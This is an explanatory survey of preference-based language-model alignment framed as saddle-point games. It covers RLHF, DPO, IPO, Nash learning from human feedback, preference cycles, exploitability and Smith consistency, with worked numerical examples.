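# Saddle-point and game-theoretic optimisation for preference-based alignment of language models

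## Preference data, policies and saddle points

Preference-based alignment comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers use these choices to adjust the model being trained. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF is a maximisation problem in which developers look for the model whose responses score highest without moving too far from the starting point. A newer family of methods treats training as a game between the model and an opponent, and looks for a saddle point, a pair of choices at which neither side gains by changing alone. These methods take most of their vocabulary and much of their mathematics from standard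 RLHF.

### One prompt in training

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends an apology, a reason and a new deadline. Another suggests that the student just say they were busy. The annotator, the person or model whose comparisons supply the training signal, prefers the first.

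In a training step that uses new responses, a program draws a prompt x from a dataset that the developers fixed before training began. The model samples two responses to x. The annotator picks one as the winner, y_w, and the other becomes the loser, y_l. An optimiser then changes the model's weights slightly to make y_w more probable and y_l less probable.

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy π is the rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x its probability π(y|x). It is like a table with a row for each prompt, except that all the entries depend on the same weights, so a training step that raises the probability of one response also changes those of many others.

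Annotators disagree with each other, so a comparison is a matter of probability too. A preference model is a function P(y ≻ y' | x) giving the probability that y beats y'. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, read it as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y, and they ask only that the two orders of a pair sum to one. The Bradley–Terry model asks for much more. It gives each response a score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the preference depend on the difference alone:

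P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every response's score for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Giving each response a single score also puts all responses in one order, which rules out cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over a stored set of comparisons. The result is a reward model, which can score responses that no annotator has read.

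### The standard objective and its solution

Let π_ref be the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the prompts come from the prompt dataset and the responses from π. The second term is the KL penalty. For one prompt, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

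The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability to responses that are rare under π_ref. It is infinite if π gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref. The weight β controls how strongly the penalty discourages departures from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only near the responses used to fit it, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The average in the formula runs over responses from π, so estimating the penalty requires fresh samples from the model being trained, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*.

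The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, recall takes a few lines. Divide the objective for one prompt by β, write r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β), and collect terms:

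J(π)/β = −KL(π ‖ π_opt) + log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. The first is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_opt.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 under π_ref, and the rarer one has reward 1 and the other reward 0. With β = 10, the solution raises the probability of the better response only from 0.20 to 0.22. That probability is 0.40 with β = 1, 0.65 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1.

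The formula is exact, but developers cannot use it directly for a language model because computing Z(x) requires summing over every text the model could write. They instead approximate the solution by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model's weights in small steps.

### From the solution to a loss on pairs

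Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Write h for what remains, apart from the factor β:

h(π) = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

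Under the optimal policy, β h is exactly the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Putting β h in place of that difference in the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ(β h(π)) ].

Training now needs only stored pairs, without a reward model or new samples. Each gradient step raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), with a weight proportional to σ(−β h). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when π equals π_ref and h is zero. It is close to 1 for pairs that the policy ranks in clearly the wrong order and close to 0 for pairs that it already ranks clearly in the right order.

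Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their criticism, however, on the fact that the factor never reaches 0. Suppose there are two responses and every annotator picks the first. A Bradley–Terry probability of 1 requires an infinite reward difference, so the DPO loss keeps falling until the second response has probability zero. This happens whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference. The data can also look unanimous when people actually disagree. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). They argue that standard RLHF is less affected in practice because a fitted reward model's scores stay well short of infinity.

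Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with something bounded: the probability of winning against a fixed distribution μ of comparison responses. The objective becomes P(π ≻ μ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), and its solution has the same form as before with P(y ≻ μ) in the place of r. Without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, they show that one can reach this solution by minimising a squared loss on the stored pairs:

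L_IPO(π) = E[ (h(π) − 1/(2β))² ].

The gap h now has a finite target, and the loss penalises overshooting it as much as falling short. In the unanimous example, with π_ref and μ both uniform, the first response beats a sample from μ with probability 3/4 (half of the time it is compared with itself, which counts as an even chance) and the second does so with probability 1/4. IPO then gives the first response probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1. DPO gives it probability 1 in both cases.

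A small simulation by the same researchers agrees with the algebra. It used three responses and one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, and ran for 18,000 training steps. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to π_ref when β was large. These examples don't involve a language model, so they show that the DPO loss permits the failure but not how often it occurs in real training, where early stopping also limits it.

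The notation and scaling of IPO differ between papers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write τ for β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as (β h − 1/2)², which has the same minimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use (β h − 1)² in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, so their β is twice as large for the same target.

### Stored and newly sampled responses

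DPO and IPO in the form above are offline methods because the prompts, responses and labels all exist before training starts. Using on-policy responses takes more work, since the current model must generate them throughout training and an annotator, reward model or preference model must judge them as they arrive.

Many methods combine stored prompts with new responses. In Zeng and colleagues' description of PPO, each iteration takes a prompt from the stored collection and samples a response from the current policy. The reward model that scores the response may have been trained on comparisons collected much earlier. "On-policy" here describes only the responses, so a method can be fully on-policy without using any new prompts.

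How much the difference matters depends on coverage, that is, on how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a policy of interest would produce. Song and colleagues measure it by a ratio. A distribution μ covers a policy π with constant C if

π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y.

With C = 100, no response is more than a hundred times as likely under the policy as in the data. Global coverage requires a single constant that works for every policy. One such policy always gives the response that is rarest in the data, so C must be at least the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for the Llama 3 model, there are more than 16 billion responses of two tokens. A weaker condition requires coverage only of policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref. Song and colleagues prove, for Bradley–Terry preferences,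 that offline methods such as DPO need the global condition, while the weaker one is enough for reinforcement learning on new responses.

In a three-response example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform over y₁, y₂ and y₃, but the dataset compares only y₁ with y₂. If y₁ always wins and β = 0.5, the IPO loss fixes the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂) at about 2.72 but doesn't constrain π(y₃). The policies with probabilities (0.731, 0.269, 0) and (0.073, 0.027, 0.900) therefore both minimise the loss, although the second gives a response that nobody has judged 90% of the time. The DPO loss doesn't constrain π(y₃) either. Sampling from the second policy would expose the problem, because most samples would be y₃, which an annotator could then compare with the other responses.

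### Zero-sum games and saddle points

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so a single number f(u, v) describes the outcome. One player chooses u to make it large and the other chooses v to make it small. A saddle point is a pair (u₀, v₀) with

f(u, v₀) ≤ f(u₀, v₀) ≤ f(u₀, v) for all u and v.

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot gain by changing alone, and the right one means the same for the minimiser. Consider a game in which the maximiser picks a row and the minimiser a column:

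| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

If each player must settle on a single option, there is no saddle point. When the maximiser chooses Top, the minimiser's best reply is Right. The maximiser then switches to Bottom, the minimiser switches to Left, and the maximiser returns to Top. The maximiser can guarantee at least 1 by choosing Top, and the minimiser can hold the payoff to at most 2 by choosing Right, so the two guarantees differ.

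Randomising closes the gap. The average payoff is 1.5 against either column if the maximiser plays Top half the time, and 1.5 against either row if the minimiser plays Left a quarter of the time. These two mixtures therefore form a saddle point with value 1.5. A language model's policy already randomises, because it is a probability distribution over responses.

For any game, the best guarantee of the maximiser is at most the best guarantee of the minimiser:

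max_u min_v f(u, v) ≤ min_v max_u f(u, v).

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal and a saddle point exists. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games with finitely many options and randomised choices. A more general version applies when each player chooses from a closed and bounded set that contains every weighted average of its members, and f is continuous, concave in u and convex in v. Concave in u means that averaging two choices of u gives a payoff at least as high as the average of their separate payoffs, and convex in v means that averaging two choices of v gives a payoff no higher than the average of theirs.

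When the players choose probabilities over responses, the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it meets both requirements. Subtracting a KL penalty from the maximiser's payoff keeps it concave. This reasoning does not apply to the weights of a neural network. Averaging the probabilities of two policies averages their payoffs, but averaging their weights gives a third model that the theorem does not cover. The theorem also gives no method for finding the saddle point. The cycle of replies in the table shows that players who take turns choosing their best reply can fail to reach it, even in a game with four entries.

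In alignment, the maximiser is the language model's policy, and the literature gives it three main kinds of opponent. The first is another policy. IPO measures a policy by its win probability against a fixed μ; Munos and colleagues let the opponent choose its policy too, and seek

max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

The opponent can also be a reward function. When several reward functions are plausible given the data, a cautious developer can train the policy against the one least favourable to it. Zeng and colleagues describe a related game for learning from demonstrations. One player picks the reward under which the demonstrated answers outscore the policy's answers by the widest margin, and the policy is trained to close that margin, subject to a KL penalty.

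The last kind of opponent is a set of constraint multipliers, which are adjustable penalties. Suppose a cost c(x, y) measures how unsafe a response is and developers want its average to stay below a limit b. They can then solve

max_π min_(λ≥0) E[r(x, y)] − λ (E[c(x, y)] − b).

If the policy exceeds the limit, the minimiser can make the payoff arbitrarily low by raising λ. Otherwise, the minimiser's best choice is λ = 0. Because λ has no upper bound, guaranteeing a saddle point requires an extra condition, usually that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

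## The preference game and its equilibrium

In the preference game, two players each submit a policy. A prompt x comes from the prompt dataset, each policy samples a response to it, and the first player's payoff is the probability that its response wins the comparison. The average payoff is

P(π ≻ π') = E[ P(y ≻ y' | x) ], with y from π and y' from π'.

The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π'), so the first player solves max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π') to find the policy with the highest worst-case probability of being preferred.

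Let v be the value of the game. The first player can secure v, and by the minimax theorem the second can hold the first to v, which leaves the second with 1 − v. Both players choose from the same set of policies and face the same task, so they must be able to secure the same amount. Hence v = 1 − v, which gives v = 1/2.

An equilibrium policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half against every opponent. This holds whichever player uses it, so the game has a saddle point where both players use the same policy, and training needs only one model playing against itself. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* that this considerably reduces the resources needed when each player has billions of parameters. If a policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, the game splits into one small game per prompt, so a single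 prompt is enough to show how it works.

### From dueling bandits to language models

The idea is older than its use in alignment. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. A search engine does this when it mixes two rankings of documents on one page and records how the user responds. Earlier work mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) drops this assumption as too strong, because a population's preferences can form a cycle, and proposes the von Neumann winner instead. This is a probability distribution over options such that an option drawn from it wins at least half the time against any given option, counting a tie as half a win. The minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and if there is a Condorcet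 winner, the distribution puts all its probability on that option.

They extended the definition to problems with a context, such as a description of the user, where the winner is a random mixture of policies from some fixed class. In 2023, Munos and colleagues applied the same game to language models, with prompts as contexts and responses as options, and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. They replaced the mixture with a single policy and added a KL penalty for each player. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this approach as a continuation of the earlier work.

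### Three responses in a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time.

| Chance that the row beats the column | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 70% | 43% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 47% |

A developer unaware of the cycle draws pairs uniformly, collects a very large number of comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model. Munos and colleagues prove that such a fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the pairs, so the model ranks the responses A, C, B. The fitted scores are about 0.55 for A, 0 for C and −0.14 for B. They give A a 63% chance of beating C, 23 percentage points above the true figure of 40%. The predictions for A over B (67%) and C over B (53%) are off by the same amount.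 With a weak KL penalty, RLHF on these scores produces a policy that nearly always answers A, and a policy that always answers C beats it 60% of the time.

More comparisons of the same kind would not help, because the fit already uses the exact probabilities. A different mix of responses would change the ranking. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and the rest are split evenly, C comes first with an average win rate of 56%. If 80% are C, B comes first with 62%. A preference model that takes both responses as input avoids this dependence in principle, since its target for each pair is that pair's win probability. Munos and colleagues add that some dependence on the mix remains when data is limited or the model is imperfect.

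The equilibrium plays A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin over 50% in the comparison between the other two: 20 points for B over C, 10 for C over A and 40 for A over B. Against this mixture the three responses win with probability

- A: (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
- B: (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2
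- C: (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5/7 = 1/2

Any opponent is a mixture of A, B and C, so no opponent beats this policy more than half the time. C gets the largest share despite its mediocre average, because only B beats it and B is too weak against A to appear often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairs sampled from the policy would give all three responses the same score.

Dudík and colleagues also prefer this solution to a ranking by average win rate because duplicates can change the ranking. If three identical copies replace C, B's average over the five entries becomes 54% and A's becomes 52%, so B ranks first although no comparison has changed. The equilibrium only divides C's 4/7 among the copies. This does not settle whether developers should want a policy that beats or ties every rival, which is disputed.

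When preferences contain no cycle, maximising reward and solving the game usually give the same policy. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats all the others, and always giving it is the equilibrium. The two objectives can still differ if a constraint prevents the policy from always giving that response. In an example from Munos and colleagues, y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. The best expected reward, 0.73, comes from giving y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third. Always giving y₃ earns only 0.69, but it beats that mixture with probability 50/99. A KL penalty acts as a softer constraint, so the choice between maximising reward and maximising win rate can matter even when preferences are transitive.

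### Adding the KL penalties

The regularised game charges both players for departing from the reference policy:

V_β(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Swapping the players still turns the payoff V into 1 − V, so the value remains 1/2 and one policy can play both sides.

To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent π' fixed. The last term is then a constant, and what remains is the IPO objective with π' as the comparison distribution, so the best reply is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/β). At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, which must be the best reply to itself:

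π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π)/β ) / Z.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write this as π ∝ π_ref exp(Pπ/β), where Pπ is the list of win rates against π. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics.

Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one solution. Uniqueness takes only a few lines. Suppose π and ν both satisfy the equation. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, multiply by π(y) − ν(y) and sum over all responses:

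KL(π ‖ ν) + KL(ν ‖ π) = (1/β) Σ_y Σ_y' (π(y) − ν(y)) P(y ≻ y') (π(y') − ν(y')).

Each pair of responses appears twice on the right, once with P(y ≻ y') and once with P(y' ≻ y), and these two probabilities sum to one. The double sum is therefore half the square of Σ_y (π(y) − ν(y)), which is zero because the probabilities under each policy sum to one. Both divergences must then be zero, so π and ν are the same policy.

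In the A–B–C example with a uniform reference and β = 1, the solution is about (0.366, 0.308, 0.326). Against this policy, A has a win rate of 0.591, B of 0.419 and C of 0.475. The exponentials of these win rates are 1.805, 1.520 and 1.608, and dividing each by their sum, 4.933, recovers the policy. Because A beats this policy 59% of the time, the regularised equilibrium lacks the original game's guarantee of winning at least 50% of the time against any opponent.

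A weaker guarantee survives. At the equilibrium, V_β(π, π') is at least 1/2 for every opponent, which rearranges to

P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − β [ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The policy still wins at least half the time against any opponent that is at least as close to the reference as it is. A policy that always answers A is much further away, with a divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.003 for the equilibrium. Divergences are much larger in a language model. A policy that always gives the same 200-token response has a divergence of 139 if each token has probability one half under the reference. The inequality guarantees nothing against such an opponent unless β is below about 0.004.

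The fixed-point equation has π on both sides, and repeatedly substituting the latest policy into the right-hand side can fail to solve it. With β = 0.01 and a uniform start, the first step gives almost pure A, the next almost pure C, then B, then A again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Algorithms that reach the equilibrium have to damp or average these swings.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from the equilibrium of the original game. It is one half minus the policy's worst win rate:

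exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min_π' P(π ≻ π').

Zhou and colleagues use a duality gap that is twice this number. It is the highest win rate any opponent has against π minus the lowest win rate π has against any opponent. Because the payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, at least one of the strongest opponents always plays a single response, so with three responses it is enough to check each one.

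| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Strongest opponent | Its win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | C | 60% | 0.100 |
| Uniform reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | A | 60% | 0.100 |
| Regularised, β = 1 | 0.366, 0.308, 0.326 | A | 59.1% | 0.091 |
| Regularised, β = 0.1 | 0.434, 0.148, 0.418 | A | 51.7% | 0.017 |
| Regularised, β = 0.01 | 0.306, 0.134, 0.560 | C | 50.4% | 0.004 |
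| Equilibrium | 0.286, 0.143, 0.571 | any | 50% | 0 |

Always choosing the response that the reward model ranks first is as exploitable as choosing at random. With β = 1, the regularised equilibrium is hardly better, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty allows the odds between two responses to change by a factor of at most e.

Tiapkin and colleagues measure exploitability inside the regularised game, with V_β in place of the win rate, so all three regularised policies in the table have zero exploitability in their own games. A reported value near zero is hard to interpret without knowing which game it refers to. Nobody can check every response a language model could give. Win rates against a few chosen opponents therefore give only a lower bound on exploitability, since a stronger opponent may exist.

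### How often preferences form cycles

Preference cycles can arise within one person's judgements, or from combining several people's judgements even when no individual's are cyclic. Tiapkin and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work for cycles within one person's judgements and Kenneth May's 1954 work for those that come from combining. Both works predate language models, so neither shows how often cycles occur in judgements of model responses.

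The second kind can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

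However, combining rankings cannot produce every cycle. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a group of people with fixed rankings the three percentages add up to at most 200, whereas in the A–B–C example they add up to 220. If each person always gives the same verdict on a pair, at least a fifth of the people must hold cyclic preferences themselves. The example illustrates how the game works, but disagreement among people with consistent rankings could not produce a cycle this strong.

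Theory suggests that a majority cycle is almost inevitable when there are many responses. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward function can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. They then assume that at least three annotators draw their rankings at random from a model that favours some responses over others within fixed limits. Under this assumption, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Under similar conditions, the probability that one response beats all others tends to zero. Ties aside, the unregularised equilibrium must mix if and only if no such response exists. These probabilities depend on the assumed rankings, and the first result requires only one cycle, which is a weak condition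 when there are thousands of responses. When three people rank three responses entirely at random, only 12 of the 216 outcomes (5.6%) contain a majority cycle.

Most direct measurements are of language models acting as annotators or judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers that triples of models gave to the same instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were 20.9% to 22.9%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so much of the weaker judge's result could be noise. When Xu and colleagues averaged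 GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives a lower rate, 2.0%, for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset, and also finds less intransitivity in the stronger of two judges.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any group connected by cycles, with a verdict that changes with the order of presentation treated as a tie. If ten responses follow a perfect ranking except that the last beats the first, all ten belong to one such group and the score is 100%, although only 8 of the 120 possible triples (6.7%) are cyclic. Yu and colleagues also removed the judgements responsible for the cycles, about a fifth of the data, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Its agreement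 with people rose by 0.6%, so the discarded judgements evidently did little to help predict human choices.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such results. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, jokes and moral dilemmas about a runaway car. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single noisy ranking failed to explain the choices, and inconsistencies remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, so one model can resemble a group of people who disagree. But in 8 of the 28 combinations,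 a single ranking carried almost all the weight in the mixture.

Their test is also stricter than a search for cycles. It requires that if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A beats C at least 90% of the time. A result of 70% violates this without any cycle. The failures are good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't show how often no response beats all the others, which is the case where the game's answer differs most from a ranking.

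Some researchers construct preference cycles for their experiments. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses triples in which each response outscores another on a different attribute, such as honesty or helpfulness, and labels each pair by the attribute on which it is compared. A preference model that learns these labels can represent cycles, whether or not annotators produce any. It remains unknown how often people's judgements of language-model responses form cycles. Measuring this would require the same people to judge all three pairs in many triples, more than once, to separate stable cycles from careless answers and disagreement between annotators.

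## Whether the equilibrium is the right target: theorems and rival games

Three claims support using the equilibrium as a training target. No opponent beats it more than half the time, it exists even when preferences form a cycle, and it depends less than a reward model does on which responses annotators compared. Building on the first claim, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define a policy as aligned if no alternative dominates it, whether or not it maximises some hidden score. All three claims hold for an exact solution with a known preference function. Developers might still have reason to want a different policy, and several researchers have proposed other targets.

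The claim about data is the easiest to check. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) uses the three rankings from the earlier example of a majority cycle, with each now held by a third of the annotators. Two thirds therefore prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. If the dataset omits the comparison of y₁ with y₃, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks y₁ first and predicts that it beats y₃ 80% of the time, although the true figure is 33%. Omitting a different pair would put y₂ or y₃ first. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time whichever pairs the dataset contains, provided that the preference model is right about all three pairs.

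That proviso matters because a preference model that was never trained on a comparison of y₁ with y₃ also has to extrapolate the result, and nothing in the game corrects a wrong prediction.

### Payoffs and the Smith set

The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't justify using the plain win probability as the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the payoff P(y ≻ y') with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be any function, and ask which choices of Ψ lead to sensible solutions. They assume no KL penalty and no exact ties between different responses.

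Their main criterion comes from voting theory. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by a majority. With three responses and no ties, it contains either the one response that beats both others or, if there is a cycle, all three. A game is Smith consistent if its solutions never use a response from outside the set. For any Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

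Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

The first condition makes the game symmetric between the players, and the second makes losing a comparison worse than drawing it. Selecting a Condorcet winner whenever one exists requires only the weaker condition that Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2.

In the earlier cycle, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. If we add a response D that loses to each of them by 49% to 51%, the Smith set is still A, B and C.

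| Payoff for win probability t | Smith consistent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t − 1/2 | yes | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0 |
| log( t/(1 − t) ) | yes | 0.246 | 0.118 | 0.637 | 0 |
| +1 for a majority, −1 for a minority, 0 for a tie | yes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| t − 1/2, with negative values doubled | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The payoff in the last row would still select a Condorcet winner if one existed. There is none here, and the best mixture of A, B and C guarantees only −0.05 because each of them can lose heavily. D guarantees −0.02, so the solution is to give D every time, although it loses to everything else.

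The other three payoffs all give mixtures that avoid D, but the proportions of the other responses differ. Smith consistency therefore supports the equilibrium's choice of responses but not the proportions in which it mixes them. Only the plain win probability guarantees that no response beats the mixture more than 50% of the time. B beats the log-odds mixture 53% of the time, and A beats the uniform mixture 60% of the time.

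These conditions also matter for preference models, because Shi and colleagues treat a learned model as a distorted copy of the true preferences. If the model identifies the majority's choice in every pair and assigns 50% when the two responses are identical, the game still finds a Condorcet winner. Smith consistency also requires the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to sum to one. Several models in use, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained, don't guarantee this. Averaging the verdicts from both orders would ensure it.

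### When a bare majority takes everything

The equilibrium always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one, however small the majorities are, so a 51% preference for one of two responses has the same effect as a 99% preference. How much its responses vary depends on the pattern of the majorities, and it can give the same response every time even when people are almost evenly divided.

Shi and colleagues also examine a stricter standard, preference matching, which Jiancong Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. For preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the matching policy is

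π_match(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_y' exp(r(y')).

A preference-matching policy gives each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two responses and a 51% majority, it gives the majority's choice 51% of the time. With three responses whose rewards are log 3, log 2 and 0, it gives them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. The equilibrium always gives the first response, because it beats the second 60% of the time and the third 75% of the time.

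Shi and colleagues prove that no practical choice of payoff makes every possible target distribution the unique solution of its game. They require the payoff between two different responses to be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which pairwise comparisons reveal under the Bradley–Terry model. The function must be the same however many responses there are, and a response played against itself must always earn the same constant. The proof starts from the fact that a unique solution in which every response has positive probability must earn the same payoff against each response the opponent could give. This equality must still hold after a little of the target's probability moves from one response to another, and no smooth function satisfies this requirement for all targets.

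The theorem has an exception. Let n be the number of possible responses, and let the payoff of y_i against y_j be −π_match(y_j)/π_match(y_i), plus n if i = j. The matching policy then earns −nπ_match(y_j) + nπ_match(y_j) = 0 against any y_j, and Shi and colleagues confirm that it is the only solution. This payoff is easy to set up for three responses, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

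The theorem leaves out the KL penalty used in real training. This penalty can preserve variety, but it preserves very little when its weight β is small, unless the reference policy strongly favours the minority's response. In a game with two responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium gives the better response odds of exp((t − 1/2)/β), where t is its win probability. With β = 0.25, the policy gives the response preferred by a 51% majority almost exactly 51% of the time. Pásztor and colleagues chose β = 0.001 after searching for the best setting in their experiments, and at that value the policy gives the same response more than 99.99% of the time.

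A better reply is that matching is often the wrong aim. A 49% minority has a good claim to be served on a matter of taste, but on a question of fact, a matching policy would give a wrong answer about as often as annotators mistakenly prefer it.

### Several answers for one user

Showing each user more than one answer reduces the conflict between majority and minority. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, let a model produce k responses and the user keep the best. The model wins if the user considers at least one of its responses as good as the opponent's single response.

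Sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium policy may not raise the win rate. Suppose that 51% of users prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A. The policy always gives A, so ten samples are ten copies of A, and an opponent that always gives B still wins with 49% of users. Cai and Zheng prove more generally that, for any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are preferences with a unique equilibrium policy whose samples cannot guarantee a win rate above 1/2 + ε, however many the user sees. This is a worst case, and extra samples help when the equilibrium is a mixture.

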